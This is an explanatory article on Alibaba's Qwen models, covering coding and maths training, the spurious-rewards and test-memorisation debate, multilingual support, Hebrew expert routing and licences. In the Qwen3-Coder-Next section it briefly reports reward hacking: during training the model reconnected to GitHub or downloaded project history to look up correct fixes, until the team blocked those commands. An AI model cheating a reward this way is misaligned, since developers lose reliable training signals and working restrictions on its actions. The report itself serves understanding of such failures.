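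Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash followed in September 2026 with a context window of one million tokens and a second audio encoder that detects where a sound comes from. It beat Qwen3.8-Flash on six of nine text tests. Alibaba published two software frameworks for building applications with the model, but not the model itself.

The older open models remain useful for fine-tuning. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes an experiment in which the new model had 12 hours to improve how Qwen2.5-Omni-3B transcribes the Sichuan dialect. The new model listened to samples, created 3,413 training examples and ran four rounds of training. The share of wrong characters in the older model's transcripts fell from 25.79% to 15.30%. The new model had used results from the same test set to guide its changes, so the improvement on new recordings may be smaller.

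### A small share of the downloads

In late May 2026, tech-for-dev, a site that copies Hugging Face's figures, listed 936,300 downloads for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 275,900 for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking. The site labels these figures "all-time", but they are probably Hugging Face's standard counts for the past 30 days.

The site lists Qwen3-Omni Instruct just after a Google model with 3.1 million downloads. If the list is in order of popularity, the three Qwen models together had at most 4.3 million, or about 1.5% of the 292 million downloads a month that the whole Qwen family averaged in the first seven months of 2026. If the figures really are lifetime totals, the share is far smaller. This estimate leaves out Qwen2-Audio and the 3B omni model, but they would need several million downloads a month to raise the share much.

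Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model in the same category, had 6.3 million downloads on the same site. Qwen's omni models therefore widened the range of tasks the family covers but contributed little to its download lead.

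## Coding and mathematics models

The Qwen team built Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by training the general Qwen2.5 models further on code and mathematics. By late 2024, Qwen2.5-Coder came in six sizes from 0.5B to 32B parameters, so developers could choose a model to run on anything from a laptop to a server. Qwen2.5-Math became a standard starting point for reinforcement learning research, some of which cast doubt on Qwen's mathematics scores.

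### How Qwen2.5-Coder was trained

*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes 5.5 trillion tokens of additional pretraining. The code came from public GitHub repositories in 92 programming languages. The team added programming tutorials and documentation from the web. It also had an older Qwen coding model write more examples and kept only the code that ran.

The team trained 7B models on three mixtures and chose the one with 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics. The model trained only on code did slightly better on both coding measures, with 49.8 against 48.3 on common tests and 40.3 against 38.3 on the harder BigCodeBench. These scores don't quite support the claim by Hui and colleagues that the chosen mixture beat those with more code. The text and mathematics mainly helped elsewhere, raising the MATH score from 10.3 to 33.2 and the MMLU score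 from 42.8 to 62.9.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue a text from its end, but programmers often insert code in the middle of a file. Fill-in-the-middle training prepares the model for this. Take a function of three lines:

```
def add_tax(price, rate):
    tax = price * rate
    return price + tax
```

The software moves the second line to the end and adds markers. The training text becomes a marker for "code before the gap", the first line, a marker for "code after the gap", the third line, a marker for "missing code", and the second line. The model still predicts one token after another, but by the time it reaches the missing line, it has already processed the code on both sides. The third line shows that the result must be called `tax`. When a programmer later types in an editor, the editor sends the code before and after the cursor in the same format, and the model writes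 the code between them.

The team first trained on single files of up to 8,192 tokens, then on whole repositories in sequences of 32,768 tokens, so that the model could use functions defined in other files.

Small models are good at filling in missing lines of code. In a test that removes single lines, the 1.5B base model restored 83.5% of them exactly, and the 32B model restored 88.3%. In the team's tests of the instruct models, size mattered much more for writing whole programs. These tests included HumanEval, which contains short Python tasks, and LiveCodeBench, which uses recent problems from programming competitions.

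| Model | HumanEval | MultiPL-E | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 70.7 | 56.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 88.4 | 76.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.7 | 79.4 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236B) | 85.4 | 79.9 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 79.1 | 34.6 |
| o1-mini | 97.6 | 85.1 | 60.0 |

In 2024, a model that fits on one 24 GB graphics card when quantized to 4 bits roughly matched GPT-4o at writing code. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was already far ahead on competition problems.

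### Qwen3-Coder and training in software environments

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025. The flagship is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 480 billion parameters, 35 billion of them active, and needs about 240 GB of memory even with its weights stored at 4 bits each. Qwen2.5-Coder mostly answers one request with one piece of code, but Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder by reinforcement learning to work as an agent that reads files, edits them, runs the program, and tries again if a test fails.

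*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) explains this kind of training in detail for a smaller successor. The team started from the base model of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The main steps were:

1. The team collected pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from GitHub that fixed a reported bug. It split each one into the faulty code, the fix and the tests.
2. An AI agent built an isolated environment in which the program could run, along with a script that had to tell the faulty version from the fixed one.
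3. To get more tasks, the team inserted bugs into working programs. It kept a bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed once it was removed. This produced about 800,000 tasks.
4. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B worked on such tasks, and the new model learned from its successful attempts.
5. In reinforcement learning, a specialised version of the new model attempted tasks itself. It earned a reward for solving the task and penalties for running out of steps or sending badly formed commands.
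6. The team distilled this version and three others, for web development, programming tools and single questions, into one model.

During reinforcement learning, the average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130. The model also learned to cheat by looking up the correct fix, which was often on GitHub because the bugs came from public projects. The team had removed the links to later versions of the code, but the model reconnected to GitHub or downloaded the project's history. The team blocked every command that combined a repository address with a download tool, and found no more such cheating when it inspected the attempts by hand.

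The next table gives the team's results. SWE-Bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro test bug fixing in real projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on the command line.

| Model | Parameters (active) | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80B (3B) | 70.6 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671B (37B) | 70.2 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 358B (32B) | 74.2 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
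| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B (32B) | 73.2 | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not published | 78.2 | 51.6 | 57.3 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next comes close to much larger open models at fixing bugs, but falls well behind the best of them at command-line tasks. It outscored its teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, by 58.9 to 44.9 on LiveCodeBench and by 66.2 to 60.4 on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages. The older model was slightly better at database queries and full-stack development, which covers both the visible and the server side of an application.

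By autumn 2026, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had scored 88.3% and 88.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Qwen3.8-Max had scored 86.6%, according to the developers' own figures in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

### Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math comes in 1.5B, 7B and 72B sizes. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team used each generation to help train the next. They first trained Qwen2-Math on 700 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, books, exam questions and code. They then used Qwen2-Math-72B to generate new problems and solutions, which brought the training data for Qwen2.5-Math to more than a trillion tokens.

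The instruct models can solve a problem in words, or they can write a Python program, have an interpreter run it, and continue with the result. Running code avoids arithmetic mistakes. It raised the 1.5B model's MATH score from 75.8 to 79.9 and the 72B model's from 85.9 to 88.1. GPT-4o scored 81.1 without an interpreter.

For reinforcement learning, the team combined two judgements of each solution. A program checks whether the final answer is right (*v* is 1 or 0), and a reward model gives a score *m* for the quality of the reasoning:

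r = σ(0.5m) + (v − 1)

Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the reward is positive for a correct solution and negative for a wrong one. For example, a correct but clumsy solution with *m* = −2 gets 0.27, while an elegant solution with *m* = 4 but a wrong answer gets −0.12.

Other researchers then began running their own reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math, especially the 7B base model. It was free to download, small enough for a university's computers, and strong for its size. It scored 55.4 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 20.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 53.8 for Llama 3.1 405B.

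A strong starting model also makes training more efficient. With GRPO, the usual method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are wrong, so the computation is wasted. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts all fail only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). If it has a 3% chance, they all fail 78% of the time (0.97⁸).

### Why random rewards improved Qwen

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that Qwen2.5-Math improved even when the rewards were unrelated to the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under five reward rules and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

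| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

For the incorrect answers, the researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem and used only problems where it was wrong.

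The researchers repeated the experiment with eight models besides the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math. The general Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5B models also improved when rewarded for incorrect answers. Llama and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, barely improved with random or incorrect rewards, and some models got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

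A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model had already learned. Shao and colleagues point to a behavior they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then predicted its output without an interpreter. It got 60.9% of these answers right, but only 28.0% of those without code. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code.

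If the two success rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to 59.5% (0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0), accounting for about half of the observed gain. Shao and colleagues also traced individual problems and found that, averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model had switched from words to code.

The researchers then tested the coding habit directly by forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also halved the score of the general Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons better in words and whose training gains came almost entirely from abandoning code. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers with code, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped,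 but rewarding incorrect answers still helped on MATH-500. Code reasoning is therefore an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

The training method explains how random rewards can strengthen a habit. GRPO limits how much an update can change the probability of a token. With ρ as the new probability divided by the old one, and *A* as the advantage of the answer, it maximises:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

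With ε at 0.2, the formula stops raising the probability of a token in a rewarded answer once it is 20% above its old value, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a penalised answer once it is 20% below. Between these limits, random rewards and penalties cancel out on average. Above the upper limit they can only lower the probability, and below the lower limit they can only raise it.

A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its new probability can cross either. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can get the extra pushes up but never the extra pushes down. Training on random rewards therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, although single runs sometimes improved by chance.

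In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make this bias their main explanation and treat code reasoning as one example of what it can amplify. They now also state that such gains need not reflect real improvement in ability.

### Had Qwen seen the test problems?

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, from July 2025, traces the gains to memorised test problems instead. The researchers gave models only the beginning of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", which is not enough to deduce the rest of the question. Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?" and gave the right answer, 7.

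The table shows how often models completed a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it, in percent.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen models could complete many older problems but none from the two newest tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 whether it received the full text or only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it solved five problems with the full text and none with 60% of it. This is strong evidence that the training data contained many of the older problems, probably with solutions.

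The Qwen team's filter removed problems that only resembled test questions, such as one that asks for the remainder when a sum is divided by 8 instead of 9, but it could still miss reworded copies.

The researchers then repeated the reward experiment on problems that Qwen could not have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps and, separately, on 700 with ten, and held back 300 of each for testing. Because the answers are long decimals, an answer *a* close to the true value *b* earned partial credit:

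r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If the true value is 200, an answer of 200.4 scores about 0.8.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. The researchers conclude from this that mathematical skill does not explain the gains on MATH-500.

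The experiment shows that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it can't distinguish memorised solutions from code reasoning. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in ways besides being new, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. New competition problems would be a fairer test. Shao and colleagues had tested on AIME 2025, where rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, compared with gains of about 10 points on AIME 2024. That pattern fits memorisation, but each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the differences are too small to settle the question.

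Shao and colleagues found evidence against pure recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by repeating memorised answers. When they retold a problem as a different story, however, the model stopped using code. Recall and the coding habit may overlap as explanations, because some of the solutions Qwen reproduced from partial problems contained Python code. The model may have learned the habit from the same pages that contained the problems.

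The conversation format used in the test, which the base model had never learned, accounts for much of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with that format and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards brought it to 70.8%, about what the untrained model scored without the format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that even an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise studies of this kind, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat what good prompting achieves without training.

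Later papers have not settled the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were uncontaminated because they do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that list is incomplete, since Alibaba has not published the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account and identifies layers that appear to trigger recall. But it assumes part of what it sets out to show, because it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. A model could also start answering such a question correctly because it had adapted to the format or switched to code.

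### What follows for Qwen's scores and for other research

Qwen's published scores on MATH and AIME 2024 do not reliably measure how well the models solve new problems. This applies to Qwen3 as well as Qwen2.5, since the Qwen3 base models also completed many of the old problems.

Nobody has shown how much lower the scores would be without the leaks. When the researchers averaged 16 attempts without the conversation format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 18.3% on AIME 2024 to 6.9% on AIME 2025, but its instruct version fell only from 12.3% to 10.4%. The Qwen3 base models could not complete the AIME 2025 problems, so memorisation can't explain the largest Qwen3 model's 81.5% on that test, and the larger models clearly can do mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also learned more from correct rewards on RandomCalculation than Llama 3.1 8B did.

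The leaks do not show that Alibaba trained on the tests deliberately. The problems and their solutions are on many public websites, and the team tried to filter them out but did not catch them all. Neither study covered programming benchmarks, so the coding scores need to be checked separately.

Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods, one that trains a model on its own majority answers and one that trains it on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but often did nothing for Llama or OLMo, so papers that tested such methods only on Qwen may have found a property of Qwen rather than a general way to improve reasoning.

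Reinforcement learning may still teach mathematics, since correct rewards gave the largest gains on MATH-500, had a clear advantage on AIME 2025 and were the only rewards that worked on RandomCalculation. Researchers can keep using Qwen if they add other model families, new test problems and a comparison run with random rewards. Without that run, they may mistake a 20-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 for a breakthrough, although random rewards produce the same gain.

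## What support for 119 languages and dialects means

*Qwen3 Technical Report* reports support for 29 languages in Qwen2.5 and 119 "languages and dialects" in Qwen3. The higher number applies to the Qwen3 text models but not to every Qwen model. Qwen-MT, a translation model built on Qwen3, covers 92 languages and dialects, according to MultiLingual's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3 Models for Open-Source AI in Coding, Reasoning, and Translation*. Qwen3-Omni handles text in 119 languages but generates speech in only ten. Qwen3.5 raised the count for text to 201, according to Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*.

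### The languages on the list

The table groups the languages in Qwen's launch post by family. The third column shows how many from each family the team included in its broadest test, a reading test.

| Family | On the list | In the reading test | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 67 | 40 | English, Hindi, Russian, Welsh |
| Austronesian | 12 | 7 | Indonesian, Tagalog, Javanese |
| Afro-Asiatic | 10 | 8 | Arabic, Hebrew, Maltese |
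| Turkic | 6 | 4 | Turkish, Kazakh |
| Sino-Tibetan | 4 | 3 | Chinese, Burmese |
| Dravidian | 4 | 4 | Tamil, Telugu |
| Uralic | 3 | 3 | Finnish, Hungarian |
| Tai-Kadai | 2 | 2 | Thai, Lao |
| Austroasiatic | 2 | 2 | Vietnamese, Khmer |
| Other | 9 | 7 | Japanese, Korean, Swahili |

The team does not define "dialect". Arabic has eight entries, one for the standard language and seven for regional varieties such as Egyptian and Moroccan. Chinese has three: simplified, traditional and Cantonese. The first two are scripts, not dialects. Counting Arabic and Chinese once each would reduce the list from 119 entries to 110.

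The Qwen team did not choose the supported languages by number of speakers. The list includes Friulian and Venetian, two regional languages of Italy, but not Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. The team calls Yoruba "unoptimized" and left it out of its tests.

### Training data and tokens

How well a model handles a language depends largely on how much text in that language it was trained on, and Alibaba doesn't publish those amounts. Even 0.1% of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would be 36 billion tokens, but outsiders can't tell whether Lao or Swahili got that much. In its *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored the company 0 on disclosing how it acquires its data.

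The Qwen team says its labelling system for training text works across languages, which helped it select good text in languages other than English and Chinese. It also says it increased the share of translation exercises in post-training to help languages with little available text.

The tokenizer guarantees only that the model can process any script. Computers store an English letter as one byte, a Hebrew letter as two and a Bengali letter as three. Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 entries includes every possible byte, so the tokenizer can split any text into single bytes when necessary. Most of the longer entries come from languages with a lot of text.

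| Language | Sentence | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The water is cold. | 18 | 5 |
| Swahili | Maji ni baridi. | 15 | At most 15 |
| Bengali | পানি ঠান্ডা। | 34 | About 12, at most 34 |

The English sentence needs one token for each word and one for the full stop. The estimate of 12 for Bengali assumes that the vocabulary has an entry for every letter, vowel sign and punctuation mark, but none for longer sequences. The true number depends on which Bengali sequences the vocabulary contains.

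On a service that charges by the token, the Bengali sentence would cost 2.4 times as much as the English one if it took 12 tokens, and nearly seven times as much if it took 34. The model would also take longer to write it, and less Bengali text would fit into the context window. Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries, which leaves more room for tokens that cover longer stretches of text in such languages.

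### The Qwen team's own tests

The reading test, Belebele, asks multiple-choice questions about short passages and exists in 122 language variants. The team used 80 of them and excluded 42 as unoptimized, so 39 of Qwen3's 119 languages have no Belebele score. The table gives scores in percent, with Qwen3's thinking mode off. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Family | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
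|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 58.8 | 76.0 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 85.5 | 89.2 |
| Austronesian | 53.0 | 65.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 70.6 | 84.1 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 50.8 | 65.6 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 80.4 | 85.9 |
| Dravidian | 43.3 | 65.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 67.8 | 83.5 |
| Uralic | 54.3 | 74.0 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Other | 43.9 | 61.0 | 77.0 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 87.0 |

Between Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, the score rose by 16 points for Dravidian languages but by less than two for Uralic ones. The team's list for Qwen2, which also had 29 languages, included none from either family. Yet Qwen2.5 could already read the Uralic languages Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian well. The rise from 29 to 119 therefore reflects both real progress and the addition of languages that earlier models already partly handled.

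Whether Qwen3 beat Google's Gemma 3 depended on model size and whether Qwen3's thinking mode was on. Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen3-32B in six of the ten language families with thinking off, but Qwen3-32B won eight with thinking on. Among the 4B models, Qwen3 won seven even with thinking off.

The team ran six other multilingual tests, each covering 8 to 55 languages. One translates the AIME 2024 mathematics problems into 55 languages. With thinking on, the 235B model scored 85.7 on the English originals and averaged 80.8 on the translations. The 4B model's score dropped further, from 73.8 to 60.7. But Qwen's base models could complete some of the original AIME 2024 problems from memory, and a model that recognises a translated problem may recall its solution.

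The Qwen team gives detailed results for only 12 languages, all of them with plenty of text online. Some of these results rest on very few questions, because the team used only a tenth of the questions in INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages. The German INCLUDE scores are all multiples of about 7.1, which implies 14 questions. Qwen3-0.6B scored 57.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.0, a difference of one question that is almost certainly due to chance.

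### Swahili in an independent test

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, tested Qwen3 on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that human translators put into other languages. They used ten languages and averaged three runs. These are the scores with thinking off:

| Model | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.87 | 74.00 | 68.67 | 15.87 | 70.21 |
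| Qwen3-14B | 86.00 | 81.60 | 80.20 | 43.80 | 77.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.60 | 83.60 | 80.80 | 65.20 | 80.52 |

Swahili is on Qwen3's list of supported languages, but without thinking mode the 4B model solved only about 40 of the 250 Swahili test problems. The same model's average score across the other nine languages tested was 76.3. Thinking mode raised the Swahili score to 26.80 for the 4B model, 60.80 for the 14B and 71.80 for the 32B.

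A shortage of Swahili training text is a more likely cause of this weakness than the tokenizer. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so its text needs relatively few bytes, yet Thai and Bengali score far higher despite needing three bytes per character.

The models also often failed to reply in Swahili to Swahili questions. Ye and colleagues found that 26.4% of the 4B model's answers were in Swahili, compared with 49.6% of the 14B's and 64.0% of the 32B's. For most of the other languages, the rate was above 90%. The 14B model's share of correct answers with thinking on was higher than its share of answers in Swahili, so some of its correct answers must have been in another language, which would make them of little use to someone who reads only Swahili.

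Qwen3 reasons in English for most languages, but it uses Russian or Chinese for mathematics problems written in those languages. Ye and colleagues trained the models to choose a reasoning language for each problem, using only text the models had generated. The 4B model's Swahili score rose only slightly, from 26.80 to 27.33. The training helped more on CulturalBench, a set of English questions about 45 countries and regions, where it raised the 14B model's score from 78.24 to 81.58. Qwen3 may have learned more about some local customs than it uses when it reasons in English.

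The researchers' results on difficult problems look less reliable. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 26.67 on the English AIME problems, compared with 81.4 in the Qwen team's test. Their software stopped any answer that repeated an earlier block of text, which may have cut off long reasoning. The cutoff should matter much less for short answers to school problems.

### How Qwen3 routes Hebrew text

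Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, looked for the effects of scarce training data inside Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran 1,300 passages through the base model in Hebrew and English and recorded which of the 128 experts in each layer processed each token. They measured how evenly a layer used its experts by the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the layer's work that goes to expert *i*. If all 128 experts do equal work, H is 7. If 16 experts share the work equally and the rest do nothing, H is 4.

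In the last layers, the entropy fell sharply for Hebrew but not for English, which means a small group of experts handled most of the Hebrew tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Qwen3 had this problem even though its developers list many more training languages than the 20 listed for Nemotron.

Qwen3's global-batch balancing may have allowed the model to send all Hebrew text to a few experts. If Hebrew makes up a tiny part of the batch, this has almost no effect on the penalty for using experts unevenly.

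Bar Joseph and colleagues then continued pretraining on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. The model spread Hebrew over more experts, though a small imbalance remained, and its results on Hebrew tests improved. The additional Hebrew text alone could have improved the results, so the experiment doesn't prove that uneven routing had limited the model's performance. The researchers also found concentrated routing for Japanese, which has far more text online than Hebrew, so concentrated routing is at most a warning sign.

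### What support means at each model size

The next table combines the two groups' results with thinking off. MMMLU is a general-knowledge exam translated into 14 languages. Random guessing would score about 25% on both MMMLU and INCLUDE.

| Model | MMMLU | INCLUDE | Swahili mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37.1 | 34.4 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 42.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.7 | 53.8 | 15.87 |
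| Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 62.5 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.6 | 67.8 | 43.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 70.9 | 65.20 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.8 | 75.6 | – |

For the 0.6B and 1.7B models, support means little more than having the language in the training data. They could be fine-tuned for tasks such as sorting messages by topic, but they often answer factual questions incorrectly. The 4B and 8B models are useful in widely written languages such as Spanish or Indonesian. When prompted in a language like Swahili, the 4B may not even reply in that language.

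The 14B and 32B models come fairly close to their English level in most of the languages tested, but the 32B scores 20 points lower on school mathematics in Swahili than in English. The 235B model did best in the Qwen team's tests, though those tests include no separate results for Swahili. For the 39 languages outside the reading test, developers should run their own tests, whatever the model's size.

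Most of Qwen's downloads go to small models, for which the claim of 119 languages means the least. Many of the most downloaded small models also belong to Qwen2.5, for which Alibaba claimed support for only 29 languages. Broader language support is therefore unlikely to explain much of the download lead.

### Why AI Singapore used Qwen

Larger Qwen models can still attract developers who work with less common languages. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, released Qwen-Sea-Lion-v4, a version of its Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asia built on Qwen3-32B. Sea-Lion has versions based on four open model families, including Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), however,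 presented the Qwen release as a move away from Llama.

The official reason for building Sea-Lion on open models applies to all of them. According to the *National Multimodal LLM Programme* page from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology agency, Sea-Lion inherits the strengths of the best open models and makes up for their lack of Southeast Asian languages. Computer Weekly reports that GPT-4 and Llama often struggle with these languages, which favours a base model with wider coverage.

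Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* (2025) also stresses that the new model runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. That requires quantization because the parameters alone take 64 GB at 16 bits. Neither argument clearly favours Qwen over Gemma, whose 27B model is slightly smaller and scored about as well on Austronesian languages in the Qwen team's reading test.

The new model built on Qwen3's existing language support with training on another 100 billion tokens of text in Southeast Asian languages, about 0.3% of the amount in Qwen3's original training data. AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. The model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages and culture.

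AI Singapore later built SEA-LION version 4.5 on Qwen3.6-27B and kept that model's tokenizer, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. The additional training can improve the model's answers in Burmese or Khmer, but the same text in those languages still takes as many tokens as it did in the original Qwen model.

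## The licences and what Alibaba keeps closed

The licence for a Qwen model varies by model. Up to 2025, Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for most sizes and its own licences for the rest. In 2026 it wrote two new licences for large models, and in November it launched a flagship without releasing the weights.

### What the licences allow and require

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify and sell a model without paying a fee. A company that passes on copies has to include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it has changed. A company that only runs the model on its own servers and sells the answers has none of these duties, because it passes on no copies. The licence also covers the developer's patents on the model. A company loses this patent licence if it files a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent.

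Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), the licence for Qwen2.5-72B, also allows commercial use, but with more conditions:

- A company needs Alibaba's permission if its product has more than 100 million monthly active users. The limit appears to apply to the whole product, so a shopping app with 120 million users would need permission even if only 1 million of them used its Qwen chatbot.
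- Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another AI model, and then makes that model available, must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation.
- A company loses the entire licence if it sues anyone on the grounds that the model or its output infringes the company's intellectual property. A newspaper that sued over copied articles would have to stop using the model.
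- Chinese law applies, and only the courts in Hangzhou can hear disputes.

The rule on outputs matters because developers often use a large model to write training examples for a small one. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Question*, the user misdelivery asked whether someone could train another model on text from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and release it under Apache 2.0, provided the documentation included the required phrase. The licence's wording suggests they could, since it lets developers choose their own terms for modified versions if they meet the other conditions.

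The Qwen Research licence has nearly the same text, but it permits only non-commercial use, which Qwen defines as "for research or evaluation purposes only". Commercial users of any size must request a separate licence.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 resembles the Qwen licence but has a much higher user limit. According to the news site Forkast, companies with fewer than 700 million monthly active users can use Llama commercially for free. Meta counts the users of all of a company's products in the month before the model's release, so later growth doesn't matter. Alibaba's limit has no such cut-off date. Meta is stricter about names. Products that contain Llama must display "Built with Llama", and the name of any model trained with it must begin with "Llama".

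| | Apache 2.0 | Qwen licence | Qwen Research licence | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free commercial use | Yes | Up to 100 million monthly users | No | Up to 700 million monthly users at release |
| Naming duty | None | For AI models trained with it | For AI models trained with it | For products and for AI models trained with it |
| Lawsuit that ends the licence | Patent suit (ends the patent licence only) | Any intellectual property suit over the model | Any intellectual property suit over the model | Any intellectual property suit over the model |
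| Courts | Not specified | Hangzhou | Hangzhou | California |

### A start-up with four Qwen2.5 models

Suppose a start-up sells bookkeeping software and wants to use four sizes of Qwen2.5. The 1.5B model would sort receipts on customers' phones, and the 3B would draft short messages there. The 7B would answer questions on the start-up's server. The 72B would handle difficult questions and write training examples for the 1.5B.

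The 7B has an Apache licence and stays on the server, so the start-up has no duties to fulfil. The 1.5B has the same licence, but customers receive a copy, so the app must include the licence text and notices. The documentation must also display "Improved using Qwen" because the start-up trained the 1.5B on outputs of the 72B.

The start-up can use the 72B commercially until its product passes 100 million monthly users, a number bookkeeping software is unlikely to reach. But it needs a licence from Alibaba to sell a product that contains the 3B. It can test the 3B without one, since evaluation counts as non-commercial use. The easiest solution is to replace the 3B with the 1.5B, or with Qwen3-4B, which has an Apache licence and needs only slightly more memory.

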